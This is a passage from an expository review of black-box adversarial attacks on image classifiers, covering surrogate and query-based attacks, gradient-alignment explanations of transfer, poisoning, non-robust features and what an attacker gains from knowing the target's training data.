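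SVMs made poor substitutes. An SVM matched 79.80% of another SVM's labels but only about 12% of the deep network's or logistic regression's, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Yet an SVM trained on the full training set had been a strong source of transferable examples. How well a surrogate works can therefore depend on whether the attacker has labelled data or can only query the target.

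### The attacks on Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues then tried the method on machine learning services run by Amazon and Google. They uploaded MNIST to each service, let it train a classifier, and queried that classifier as an outsider would. They discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned along with its labels. They used 100 MNIST test images as seeds and again attacked with one gradient step of ε = 0.3 on the 10,000 test images.

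| Queries | Amazon, deep-network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, deep-network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The percentages are the shares of altered images that the hosted models misclassified. Amazon's documentation later revealed that its service used logistic regression, which fits the strong result for the logistic regression substitute at 800 queries. Google did not disclose its method.

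The deep-network substitutes improved considerably with more queries. This supports Goodfellow's argument that an attacker who copies the target can succeed more often by putting in more effort. The logistic regression substitute for Amazon gained almost nothing after the first 800 queries because it was already close to the maximum.

Papernot and colleagues trained both models on MNIST themselves, with little or no control over the settings. Neither was a commercial system in use, so the results are weaker evidence that such systems were easy to fool than is often assumed. Both models misclassified about 8% of clean test images, which inflates the success rates, and the perturbations were large. The seeds came from the MNIST test set, which closely resembles the training set, whereas an attacker on a real service might have to guess what its training images looked like.

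The experiment also didn't include an attacker who makes no queries. In the within-technique test, which offers a rough comparison, logistic regression examples transferred more than 94% of the time at the same ε without any queries. So the 800 queries probably did little to raise the success rate against Amazon, but they let an attacker with 100 images do about as well as one with 10,000 labelled images and the right algorithm.

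### Retraining the target on the attacker's examples

One possible defence is to add the adversarial examples, correctly labelled, to the training set. Papernot and colleagues did this and had Google's service train a new model, which had a clean accuracy of 91.25%. They then trained a new deep-network substitute without the refinements. The new Google model misclassified 94.2% of the substitute's adversarial examples after three rounds and 100% after six, compared with 84.50% and 97.17% for the old model, so the retrained model did worse, if anything. They suspected that Google was using a simple type of model that cannot learn to resist such attacks, but could not check.

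The retraining was also a crude version of adversarial training, which normally generates new adversarial examples against the model's current weights throughout training. Google's service did not allow this, so Papernot and colleagues trained their own digit classifier, generating new examples after every batch of training images. They attacked it with examples made on the classifier itself and with examples made on a substitute.

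| ε used in training | ε used in the attack | Success of examples made on the target | Success of examples made on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

When the target was adversarially trained at ε = 0.15, an attacker with only a substitute did better than one with the target's weights. Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking. The training left the target's weak points in place but made its gradient a poor guide to them, while the substitute's gradient still led to them. Training at ε = 0.3 stopped the attack at that budget. But both the training and the attack used single gradient steps, so an iterated attack might have done better.

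*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) reports that many researchers were using this substitute attack to show that their own defences withstood black-box attackers. This was a weak test, since the paper's own method, which assumes more knowledge of the target, succeeded 2 to 3.4 times as often against three versions of one defence at the same level of distortion.

### Searching on the target directly

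Substitute training worked much less well on tasks harder than digit recognition. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, describe it as effective only for very small datasets. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still lists the need for training data that closely resembles the target's as a drawback of surrogate attacks.

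Alternatively, the attacker can skip the copy and search for an adversarial example on the target itself. If the target returns probabilities, he can estimate its input gradient. He queries the target with one pixel made slightly darker, then slightly lighter, and the difference between the two probabilities gives the slope for that pixel. A full gradient takes two queries per pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit. ZOO, an early attack of this kind, needed more than two million queries on average for a photograph from the ImageNet dataset. Later attacks change all the pixels at once in random directions and average the results, which gives a rougher gradient with far fewer queries.

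If the target returns only a label, most small changes to an input have no visible effect. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the label usually changes only when an input crosses the boundary between two classes. The attacker therefore has to search in a narrow region around that boundary. A common method is to start with an image that already has the wanted label and move it gradually towards the original while keeping that label.

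*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reports that with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best attack using only the target's labels succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks using all its probabilities almost always succeeded in the same setting. The substitute attacks of 2016 had worked with labels alone, but only on simple tasks, and they did not have to make the target give a particular wrong label.

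The two methods also differ in how many queries they need. Training a substitute takes a fixed number, after which the attacker can alter any number of images without querying the target again. A direct search has to start again with every image.

### Starting with a surrogate and finishing with queries

Suya and colleagues (2019) combined the two approaches. Their attacker has several pretrained models for the same task as the target, which returns probabilities. He makes an adversarial example on the pretrained models and sends it to the target. If it works, the attack has used only one query. If it fails, he starts a direct search from the failed example instead of the original image, but still measures the perturbation budget from the original.

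The table gives the average number of queries per successful example with AutoZOOM, one of the two search methods tested. CIFAR10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The attacks on ordinary models were targeted, and those on adversarially trained models were untargeted.

| Target | Examples that worked at once | Queries, starting from the original | Queries, starting from the surrogates' example |
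|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.1% | 50,102 | 49,776 |
| CIFAR10, adversarially trained | 10.1% | 2,632 | 2,532 |

Some of the reduction in queries comes from examples that worked immediately, but failed examples helped too. When Suya and colleagues left out the immediate successes, the number of queries for the ordinary MNIST model still fell from 3,248 to 770. On ImageNet, where almost no examples transferred directly, starting from a failed example reduced the number of queries by about a third.

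The method barely helped against adversarially trained targets, because the surrogates were ordinary models. When Suya and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates against the CIFAR10 target, 40.7% of examples worked immediately, and the saving in queries rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. The same surrogates did much worse than ordinary ones against an ordinary target. No combination of the five CIFAR10 surrogates had a high transfer rate against both kinds of target. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target was adversarially trained, although he could also learn this by trying both sets of surrogates on a few images.

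Suya and colleagues also tested whether retraining the surrogates on the target's answers during the attack, much as in the 2016 loop, would improve them. On MNIST, retraining on the answers collected by the other search method, NES, raised the surrogates' transfer rate from 60.6% to 77.9%. On CIFAR10, the same procedure lowered it from 65.6% to 33.4%, and using the answers collected by AutoZOOM lowered it to 8.6%. Suya and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that the search produces too many near-copies of the same few images to be good training data. This is further evidence that the success of substitute training on digits doesn't carry over easily to photographs.

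Average query counts can also overstate how many queries an attacker needs if he can choose his images. Suya and colleagues considered an attacker who wants adversarial examples for any 10 of 1,000 images, against the adversarially trained CIFAR10 model. Attacking images in random order, and searching on each until the attack succeeded or reached its query limit, took 24,054 queries. Trying one surrogate example for every image before starting any search took about 101. Starting with the images that had been easiest to attack on the surrogates reduced this to about 20.

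### Comparing attackers who know different things

Attacks that use queries differ so much in their assumptions that their success rates are hard to compare. For their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what each attacker has:

- Interactive access: whether he can query the target before submitting the final example.
- Feedback: whether the target returns only a label, the scores of the top few labels, or the scores of all labels.
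- Auxiliary data: how closely his own data overlaps with the target's, and whether he has enough of it to train a good model.

They also count pretrained surrogates as a resource, and judge a surrogate by how much its training data overlaps with the target's. An attacker who downloads a model may therefore benefit from data he has never seen. They class attacks that train substitutes on synthetic images as having complete overlap with the target's data, meaning the same kind of data, though not necessarily as much of it. This classification fits the Amazon and Google experiments, where the attacker had few images but they came from the same source as the target's.

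Some realistic combinations had received almost no attention. Many services return scores for only the top few labels, yet Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for that case. They adapted a stronger attack to this case, giving the attacker the top label's score and up to 100,000 queries. Their version clearly beat the existing one as the number of queries grew, but an attack that used only the label did better than both for most query budgets. Extra information should not make an attacker worse off, so this result reflects how little work had gone into using partial scores.

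Another re-evaluation corrected an unfair comparison. ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogate models to guide its queries, had outperformed the Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could, by trying transferred examples first and running the Square Attack only on the images where those failed.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
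|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | four | 100% | 117 |

Most of ODS-RGF's advantage had apparently come from having surrogates at all, and its particular way of using them was far from the best.

Suya and colleagues also re-tested attacks that make no queries, and found that researchers often stopped them too early. Running one iterated attack, MIDI-FGSM, for longer raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%. Its examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, so an attacker who could see only his success against the surrogates would have stopped long before his success against the target peaked. Against an adversarially trained target, however, success peaked after about ten steps. An attacker who makes no queries can't reliably tell which case he is in, but even a few queries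 would let him check.

### Query-limited attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work focuses on attackers who get only labels and can't make many queries. Most of it uses surrogates or other models trained in advance to decide where to search. The 2025 study of ray search includes a method, PARS-OPT, that combines guidance from several surrogates and improves on the study's results without surrogates. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose a starting direction before making any queries and prove that it is closer on average to the signs of the target's true gradient than a random direction is. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially with few queries, in tests that included commercial services.

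Other attacks use queries to adjust what they have learned from surrogates. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes two such attacks. CGAttack uses surrogates to train a model of which perturbations tend to work, then keeps part of that model fixed and updates the rest with the target's answers. DifAttack learns to separate the features that make an image adversarial from those that determine its appearance, then uses queries to adjust only the adversarial features.

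*Contract And Conquer* (2026) returns to training a substitute. The attacker trains a smaller model on the target's answers, attacks that model, and then narrows the region in which he looks for an adversarial example. The paper proves that this will find an adversarial example for the target within a fixed number of iterations, whether the target returns labels or probabilities. None of the 2016 experiments came with such a guarantee. The proof relies on assumptions about the substitute that the paper calls mild, and an attacker would have to know that his own substitute met them before he could rely on the guarantee.

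## Why a perturbation made for one model works on another

The MetaMind test showed that a surrogate can be useful even when it often disagrees with the target on clean images. Using a simple approximation, Demontis and colleagues conclude that a good surrogate has an input gradient that points in nearly the same direction as the target's.

### What the attacker gains from a surrogate's gradient

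The attacker adds a perturbation δ̂ to an image x with the correct label y. Demontis and colleagues measure his success by the target's loss on the altered image, ℓ(y, x + δ̂, w), where w stands for the target's weights. For small changes, the loss is close to a straight line:

ℓ(y, x + δ̂, w) ≈ ℓ(y, x, w) + δ̂ · g

Here g is the target's input gradient, and the dot means multiplying each pixel's change by that pixel's slope and adding up the results. The first term on the right is the loss on the clean image, which the attacker can't affect, and the second is the loss he adds by changing the image.

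He doesn't know g, but he can compute the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. Suppose his budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. By the same approximation, he raises the surrogate's loss most by taking a step of length ε along ĝ, which is δ̂ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖. Putting this into the second term gives his gain on the target:

gain = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ ≤ ε · ‖g‖

The gradient alignment is the cosine of θ, the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A white-box attacker can use g itself and so achieves the largest possible gain, ε · ‖g‖. Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, because its length cancels out.

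A perturbation can raise the target's loss without changing its answer. If the loss has to rise by m before the answer changes, the perturbation transfers when cos θ is at least m / (ε · ‖g‖), where ε is the size of the perturbation, g is the gradient of the target's loss, and θ is the angle between the perturbation and g. Doubling ε therefore halves the cos θ the attacker needs. This fits experiments from 2013, in which larger perturbations transferred far more often.

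The formula also shows why random noise has so little effect. In 784 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given gradient is typically about 1/√784, or 0.036, in size, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of only 0.3 with the target's gives the attacker more than eight times the gain of a typical random direction with a positive cosine.

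### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and ε is 0.5. The table shows the gain for a white-box attacker and for two attackers with different surrogates, under three ways of measuring the budget.

| What ε limits | Target's own gradient, (3, 4) | Surrogate gradient (4, 3) | Surrogate gradient (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
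| Euclidean length of the perturbation | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Change to each pixel (sign method) | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum of the changes to all pixels | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The total change allowed differs between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row. In the first row, the gradient (4, 3) has a cosine of (4·3 + 3·4) / (5·5) = 0.96 with the target's gradient, so the attacker gets 96% of the white-box gain. The gradient (4, −3) is at right angles to the target's, so the attacker gains nothing.

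With the sign method, the first surrogate works exactly as well for the attacker as the target's weights would, because its slopes have the right signs, even though they are the wrong size. The second surrogate has the wrong sign for the second pixel, so the attacker gains 0.5·3 on the first pixel but loses 0.5·4 on the second, which leaves the target slightly more confident in the correct answer than before.

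When the budget limits the sum of the changes, the best attack changes only the pixel with the steepest slope. With either surrogate, the attacker changes the first pixel. Changing the second would have been better, but he still gets three quarters of the white-box gain. The two surrogates therefore work equally well here, although one of them was useless in the first row and harmful in the second.

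Knowledge of the target therefore helps an attacker only as far as it improves the attacker's estimate of the gradient, and the attack determines which errors in the estimate matter. For example, an attacker who uses one step of the sign method and already has the correct sign for every component of the gradient would gain nothing from knowing the target's training data, architecture or even weights.

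### Gradient size, alignment and variance

Demontis and colleagues identify three quantities that affect transfer. The first is the size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, which is a property of the target alone. It tends to be smaller in simpler models, which are less able to fit every detail of their training data. A developer can simplify a model through regularisation, for example by penalising large weights during training. When Demontis and colleagues did this with a neural network, stronger regularisation reduced both the average gradient size and the error rate under attack.

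Comparing gradient sizes across learning algorithms can be misleading. In white-box tests, a logistic regression model had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Loss functions differ between algorithms, so the increase in loss needed to change the label can differ too.

The second quantity, alignment, is a cosine that is the same for a given image whichever model is the surrogate, so it alone can't explain why transfer between two models is often much stronger in one direction. In the linear account, the difference must arise because one model, as the target, has a larger gradient or changes its answer after a smaller rise in loss.

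The third is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point across different training sets:

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

E is the average over surrogates trained on different samples of the same kind of data. V doesn't appear in the formula for the gain, which takes the surrogate's gradient as given, but it affects how well an attack is likely to transfer. A complex model's loss can have many small peaks that depend on the particular training images. An iterated attack climbs the nearest peak and stops there, but a target trained on other images may have no peak at that point. A simpler surrogate's loss tends to have broader slopes, which the target is more likely to share.

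As a simplified example, suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models for the task and an individual part. The two parts are equally long, and the common part and all the individual parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two models' gradients is then 0.5. Averaging the gradients of four surrogates would halve the length of the individual part, because their individual parts partly cancel, and raise the cosine with the target's gradient to 0.63. Demontis and colleagues report that a single strongly regularised surrogate has a similar effect and takes less computation. Removing the surrogate's individual part completely would raise the cosine only to 0.71, because the target's gradient also has an individual part, which the attacker can't learn from other models.

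### Tests on digits and Android malware

Demontis and colleagues first tested these ideas on telling handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, without querying the targets, and repeated the experiment ten times with new splits of the data. They used six learning algorithms: linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method), neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For each algorithm, they trained a simple and a complex version with similar accuracy. They used the forests only as targets, because forests have no gradients from which to compute an attack.

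The iterative attacks used the same Euclidean budget for every surrogate, so these comparisons avoid the budget mismatch that made the 2016 within-technique results hard to interpret. Adversarial examples made on simpler surrogates transferred better on average, most clearly at the middle budget of ε = 2. The difference between simple and complex surrogates was statistically significant for every algorithm. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the images, or 1,180, did about as well. An attacker with a small amount of similar data and no knowledge of the algorithm could therefore fool most of the targets.

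Simpler targets were also harder to attack, so a developer may prefer a strongly regularised model for its small gradients. An attacker may also prefer to work from such a model, because its gradients approximate those of other models well.

To test the formula more directly, Demontis and colleagues measured the gradient alignment of each pair of models on clean images. Alignment correlated at 0.99 with the similarity between the perturbations made on the surrogate and on the target, but this is nearly automatic because attacks on both models follow their gradients. A better test is its correlation with the ratio of the target's error rate under a transfer attack to its error rate under a white-box attack. That correlation was 0.91, so alignment predicted actual success well, at least at the small budget of ε = 1.

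According to Gu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues measure this ratio without the linear approximation. They attack the target once with the surrogate's perturbation and once with the target's own, then divide the first change in the target's output by the second. A companion metric compares the directions in which the two models' outputs change.

Even small perturbations easily fooled the random forests. In one tree, a test asked whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Demontis and colleagues explain that the training program picks thresholds from values that occur in the data, so the threshold for a pixel that is nearly always blank in one class ends up very close to 0. A perturbation that changes almost every pixel is likely to flip at least one test on every path through a tree. This supports the suspicion that the 2016 decision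 tree's high error rates were partly due to its sensitivity to any change of that size.

The second task was malware detection with DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is represented by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative of about a million features. Their attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any, so that the app would still work. They counted how many of 1,000 malicious apps each detector classified as legitimate when it was set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate apps.

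Simple surrogates again did better than complex ones, but the random forests were much more robust than they were on digits. The attacker changed only a few features, which was unlikely to affect enough trees to change the vote. A forest's vulnerability therefore depended on how the attacker spread the changes across features. The size of the input gradient can't capture this because a random forest has no input gradient.

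### The same formula for poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data. Suciu and colleagues had already studied transfer for poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs, using an attack called StingRay. Demontis and colleagues studied poisoning meant to raise the model's error on most inputs.

The attacker adds a labelled poisoning example x_c to the training set and adjusts it to maximise L, the trained model's loss on a separate set of clean validation examples. The result has the same form as before, gain = ε · ‖∇L‖ · cos θ, but L replaces the loss on one image, and the gradient is taken with respect to x_c instead of that image. The cosine now measures how similarly changes to x_c affect the surrogate's and the target's validation losses.

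This gradient is harder to compute, because moving x_c affects L only through the weights that training produces. Demontis and colleagues start from the fact that training ends where the slope of the training loss 𝓛 with respect to the weights is zero. If x_c moves slightly, the weights have to shift so that the slope is zero again. That condition determines the shift, and the chain rule then gives the change in L:

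∇L = −(∇_{x_c}∇_w 𝓛) · (∇²_w 𝓛)⁻¹ · ∇_w L

From left to right, the three factors describe how moving the example changes the slope of the training loss, how far the weights must shift to correct this, and how that shift affects the loss on clean examples. Earlier work had used this method to poison SVMs, and Demontis and colleagues derived a version for logistic regression.

One poisoning experiment used images of the digits 8 and 9, adding up to 125 poisoning examples to 500 clean ones. Another used photographs of six well-known people from a public collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 300 training images, to test models that distinguish the most photographed person from the other five.

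As with adversarial examples, complex targets were more vulnerable to poisoning than simple ones, and gradient alignment predicted transfer. But the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the target, whereas simple surrogates had been the best general choice for adversarial examples. Simple logistic and ridge surrogates did well against linear targets. Lower variance also mattered less, and among the SVM surrogates, those with higher variance transferred better. Demontis and colleagues explain that the loss a poisoning attacker tries to raise is already fairly stable for most classifiers, so smoothing it further helps little and alignment matters more.

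A poisoning attacker may therefore benefit from knowing how strongly the developer regularised the target, and Demontis and colleagues recommend trying to find this out. An attacker making adversarial examples can usually just pick a simple surrogate. The evidence for the poisoning advice is weaker in the experiments on faces. With 20% poisoning, the average success of simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly for any algorithm (p-values from 0.11 to 0.75), probably because the training sets were small.

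Random forests resisted poisoning well, and so did neural networks when the poisoning examples came from simple linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these flexible models can fit a few odd training examples without changing their predictions on other examples. But they had no efficient way to optimise poisoning examples directly on either kind of model, so the results show only that both resisted poisoning examples made for other models.

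### Shared directions of attack

The formula explains what happens when gradients align, but not why separately trained models should have similar gradients. Each model may be vulnerable in many directions, in which case two models would probably share some. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated how many such directions there are.

Tramèr and colleagues constructed sets of perturbations that all fool the surrogate on the same image but are at right angles to one another, and tested each perturbation on the actual models. The size of such a set is limited because the squared cosines between a gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If each direction needs a cosine of at least α, there can be no more than 1/α² of them. Suppose a step along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as needed to change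 the label. A direction with a cosine of 0.2 is then enough, and there can be up to 25 such directions.

One experiment used two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, one with fewer layers than the other, and allowed perturbations of Euclidean length 5. On average, about 44 perpendicular directions fooled the shallower network, and about 25 of those also fooled the deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the shallower network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. For two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the first and only about two of those also fooled the second, though random mixtures still fooled the second 63% of the time.

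Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries by moving in a straight line from a test image until each model changed its prediction. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to the nearer boundary. This held when they moved towards an adversarial example, towards an image of another class and in random directions. An attacker who goes a little past the surrogate's boundary therefore usually crosses the target's too. The exception was SVM surrogates, for which the gap in the adversarial direction was much larger. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to the SVM's use of a separate classifier for each digit.

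In a further test, they used no surrogate. They averaged all the images of a 3 and, separately, all the images of a 7, then shifted each test image in the direction from its own class average to the other. With a Euclidean budget of 4, people could still read the digits, although some images showed a faint ghost of the other digit. Guessing between the two digits would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Target model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
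|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The difference between two averages estimated the gradient well enough to fool three of the four models about half the time or more. The attacker needed labelled images of the right kind but no knowledge of any model.

Tramèr and colleagues treat each model as a set of computed features followed by a linear classifier, and prove that the perturbation must work on some images if two conditions hold. The classifier's weights must point roughly along the difference between the class averages of those features, and the change in the pixels must shift the features in roughly the same direction. The convolutional network did not meet the second condition, which may be why it was harder to fool.

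Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a case in which transfer fails. When a linear and a quadratic model are trained to tell 3s from 7s, adversarial examples made for either one normally fool the other more than 60% of the time. The researchers gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The linear model ignored this pattern because no weighted sum of the two pixels reveals it. The quadratic model can multiply the pixels together, and it learned to rely on their product. Both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other. The pattern was artificial, but it shows that two accurate and fragile models trained on the same data need not share any weaknesses. Transfer depends on both models having learned to use the same properties of the images.

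### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models usually do learn the same properties, because the data contains patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an image into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

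- The feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is robustly useful if E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, meaning that this is still true after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within his budget.

A non-robust feature is one that helps predict the label but that an attacker could easily reverse. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, including non-robust ones. If these features come from the data, models trained separately on similar data will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a feature for one model will reverse it for the others.

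To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered photographs from CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary network would assign each one a chosen wrong class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. For example, a photograph might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

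Perturbations made for one network can contain patterns that help another network classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on images that had been perturbed to fool the first one and labeled with the wrong classes. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, it should have done no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. They then assigned the wrong classes by a fixed rule, so that everything people can see in the training images pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

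In a follow-up experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on the images they had made with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and relabelled by the fixed rule. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. This is consistent with transfer depending on shared non-robust features, though five architectures are a small sample.

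It is also unclear how far such features depend on the data alone. An architecture similar to ResNet-50 might learn more from perturbations made for a ResNet-50, and be more vulnerable to them, simply because it processes images in a similar way. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations developed against one ResNet transferred much better to other ResNets than to vision transformers, which have a different design. If the data alone determined which features a model learns, this difference should not exist.

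Other researchers have questioned how separate these features are from the ones people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are generally useful, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. An attacker, however, only needs features that both the surrogate and the target use.

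### Perturbations that depend on one set of weights

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples may have other causes. Nakkiran showed in 2019 how to make examples that fool one network but not others trained the same way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with both ordinary and non-transferring adversarial examples. Networks trained on the ordinary examples classified 62.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly when the training labels were random wrong ones, and 33.4% when the labels followed the fixed rule. With non-transferring examples, the figures were 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Crawford and colleagues call the non-transferring kind "adversarial bugs" because they exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights instead of a feature of the data.

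To find out how common bugs are in ordinary attacks, the researchers trained four more networks that differed from the attacked network only in their random starting weights. They scored each successful perturbation by how far it changed the average output of these four networks, as a fraction of the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. The table gives the share of perturbations that scored below 0.1, which means they had almost no effect on the other networks.

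| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

An attacker who trained one of these other networks would know the target's data, features, architecture and training settings, and lack only its weights. With the smallest budget, most of the perturbations that work on the target exploit something he can't see. At 8/255, hardly any do. The value of knowing the weights therefore depends heavily on the budget, even when the attacker knows everything else. (A score above 0.1 doesn't guarantee transfer, so these figures can't be converted into transfer rates.)

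The right-hand column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. Crawford and colleagues used it because they had noticed that bugs lie in narrow dips in the loss for the attacker's chosen label. Random cropping, rotation and similar small changes returned about 86% of the non-transferring examples to their original label, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label.

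This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding that perturbations made on smoother surrogates transfer better, and suggests why. An attack on a surrogate with fewer narrow dips is less likely to end in one that the target doesn't share. Adversarially trained surrogates may have a similar advantage, since *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made on them transfer across a wide range of architectures.

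### Where the linear approximation fails

The derivation assumes that the target's loss is nearly linear over the whole perturbation. If that were exactly true, a white-box attacker would always do at least as well as one with a surrogate. But in the 2016 substitute experiments, the attacker with a surrogate did better than the white-box attacker against one adversarially trained network. Demontis and colleagues saw the same with some poisoning attacks, and explain that an attack on a smooth surrogate can find damaging changes that an attack on the target misses.

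Tramèr and colleagues measured how adversarial training moves the decision boundary. In the adversarial direction, the boundaries of two ordinary networks were 0.32 apart on average, compared with 0.63 when the target was adversarially trained. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the image, so a perturbation of about 2.3 would on average have reached the target's boundary, and the attacker was allowed up to 5. The boundary had moved too little to stop the attack, as one would expect from gradient masking. In such a case, the cosine measured at the clean image is a poor predictor of how well a larger perturbation will transfer.

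If the loss were linear, an iterated attack would also gain nothing after the first step had used up the budget, because the best direction would never change. Yet Suya and colleagues greatly improved one attack by running it for longer within the same budget. The extra steps evidently improved the direction by following curves in the surrogate's loss that the target shared.

Comparing gradients also requires both models to have the same inputs. Two image classifiers both receive pixels, so a change to a given pixel is the same change for both, but their internal layers may represent the image quite differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested this by perturbing either the image or the numbers inside one of the network's layers. The perturbations to the image transferred between classifiers. Those to internal layers fooled the network they were made for but transferred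 little or not at all. Among these, perturbations to the first layer, closest to the pixels, transferred best.

An attacker can't calculate the cosine without the target's gradient, so he can't use it to compare surrogates in advance and has to rely on rules of thumb, such as choosing a simple model. If the target returns probabilities, he can estimate its gradient from queries, but then he could also use that estimate to attack the target directly.

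## What knowledge of the training data is worth

An attacker can choose what to train his surrogate on. If models share fragile features because they learn from similar data, a surrogate trained on data closer to the target's should give him better adversarial examples. He may know some things about the target's data without knowing the rest: the exact examples, where they came from, which classes the developer sorted them into, and how many are in each class. For instance, anyone can guess that a spam filter has two classes without seeing any of its training messages.

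### Sharing the whole training set

Most published transfer rates are for an attacker who has the target's exact training set, because the surrogate and the target are usually trained on the same public benchmark, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Researchers call these attacks black-box, but the attacker's knowledge is (D, X, f̂, ŵ), where D is the target's true training data. The attacker also has the target's complete list of classes.

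Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has the target's training data, because companies often discuss the types of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tried to attack the services of large technology companies but did not know what data to train a surrogate on.

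In the 2013 experiment with two halves of MNIST, adversarial examples with the larger perturbation transferred more than twice as often between networks trained on the same images as between networks that shared only their layer sizes. A benchmark that always gives the attacker the target's training set therefore covers only the case that favours the attacker. This is reasonable if the target's developer also used public data, but many developers don't. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) call more generally for benchmark attackers that better resemble real ones, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*.

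### Partly shared and fresh data

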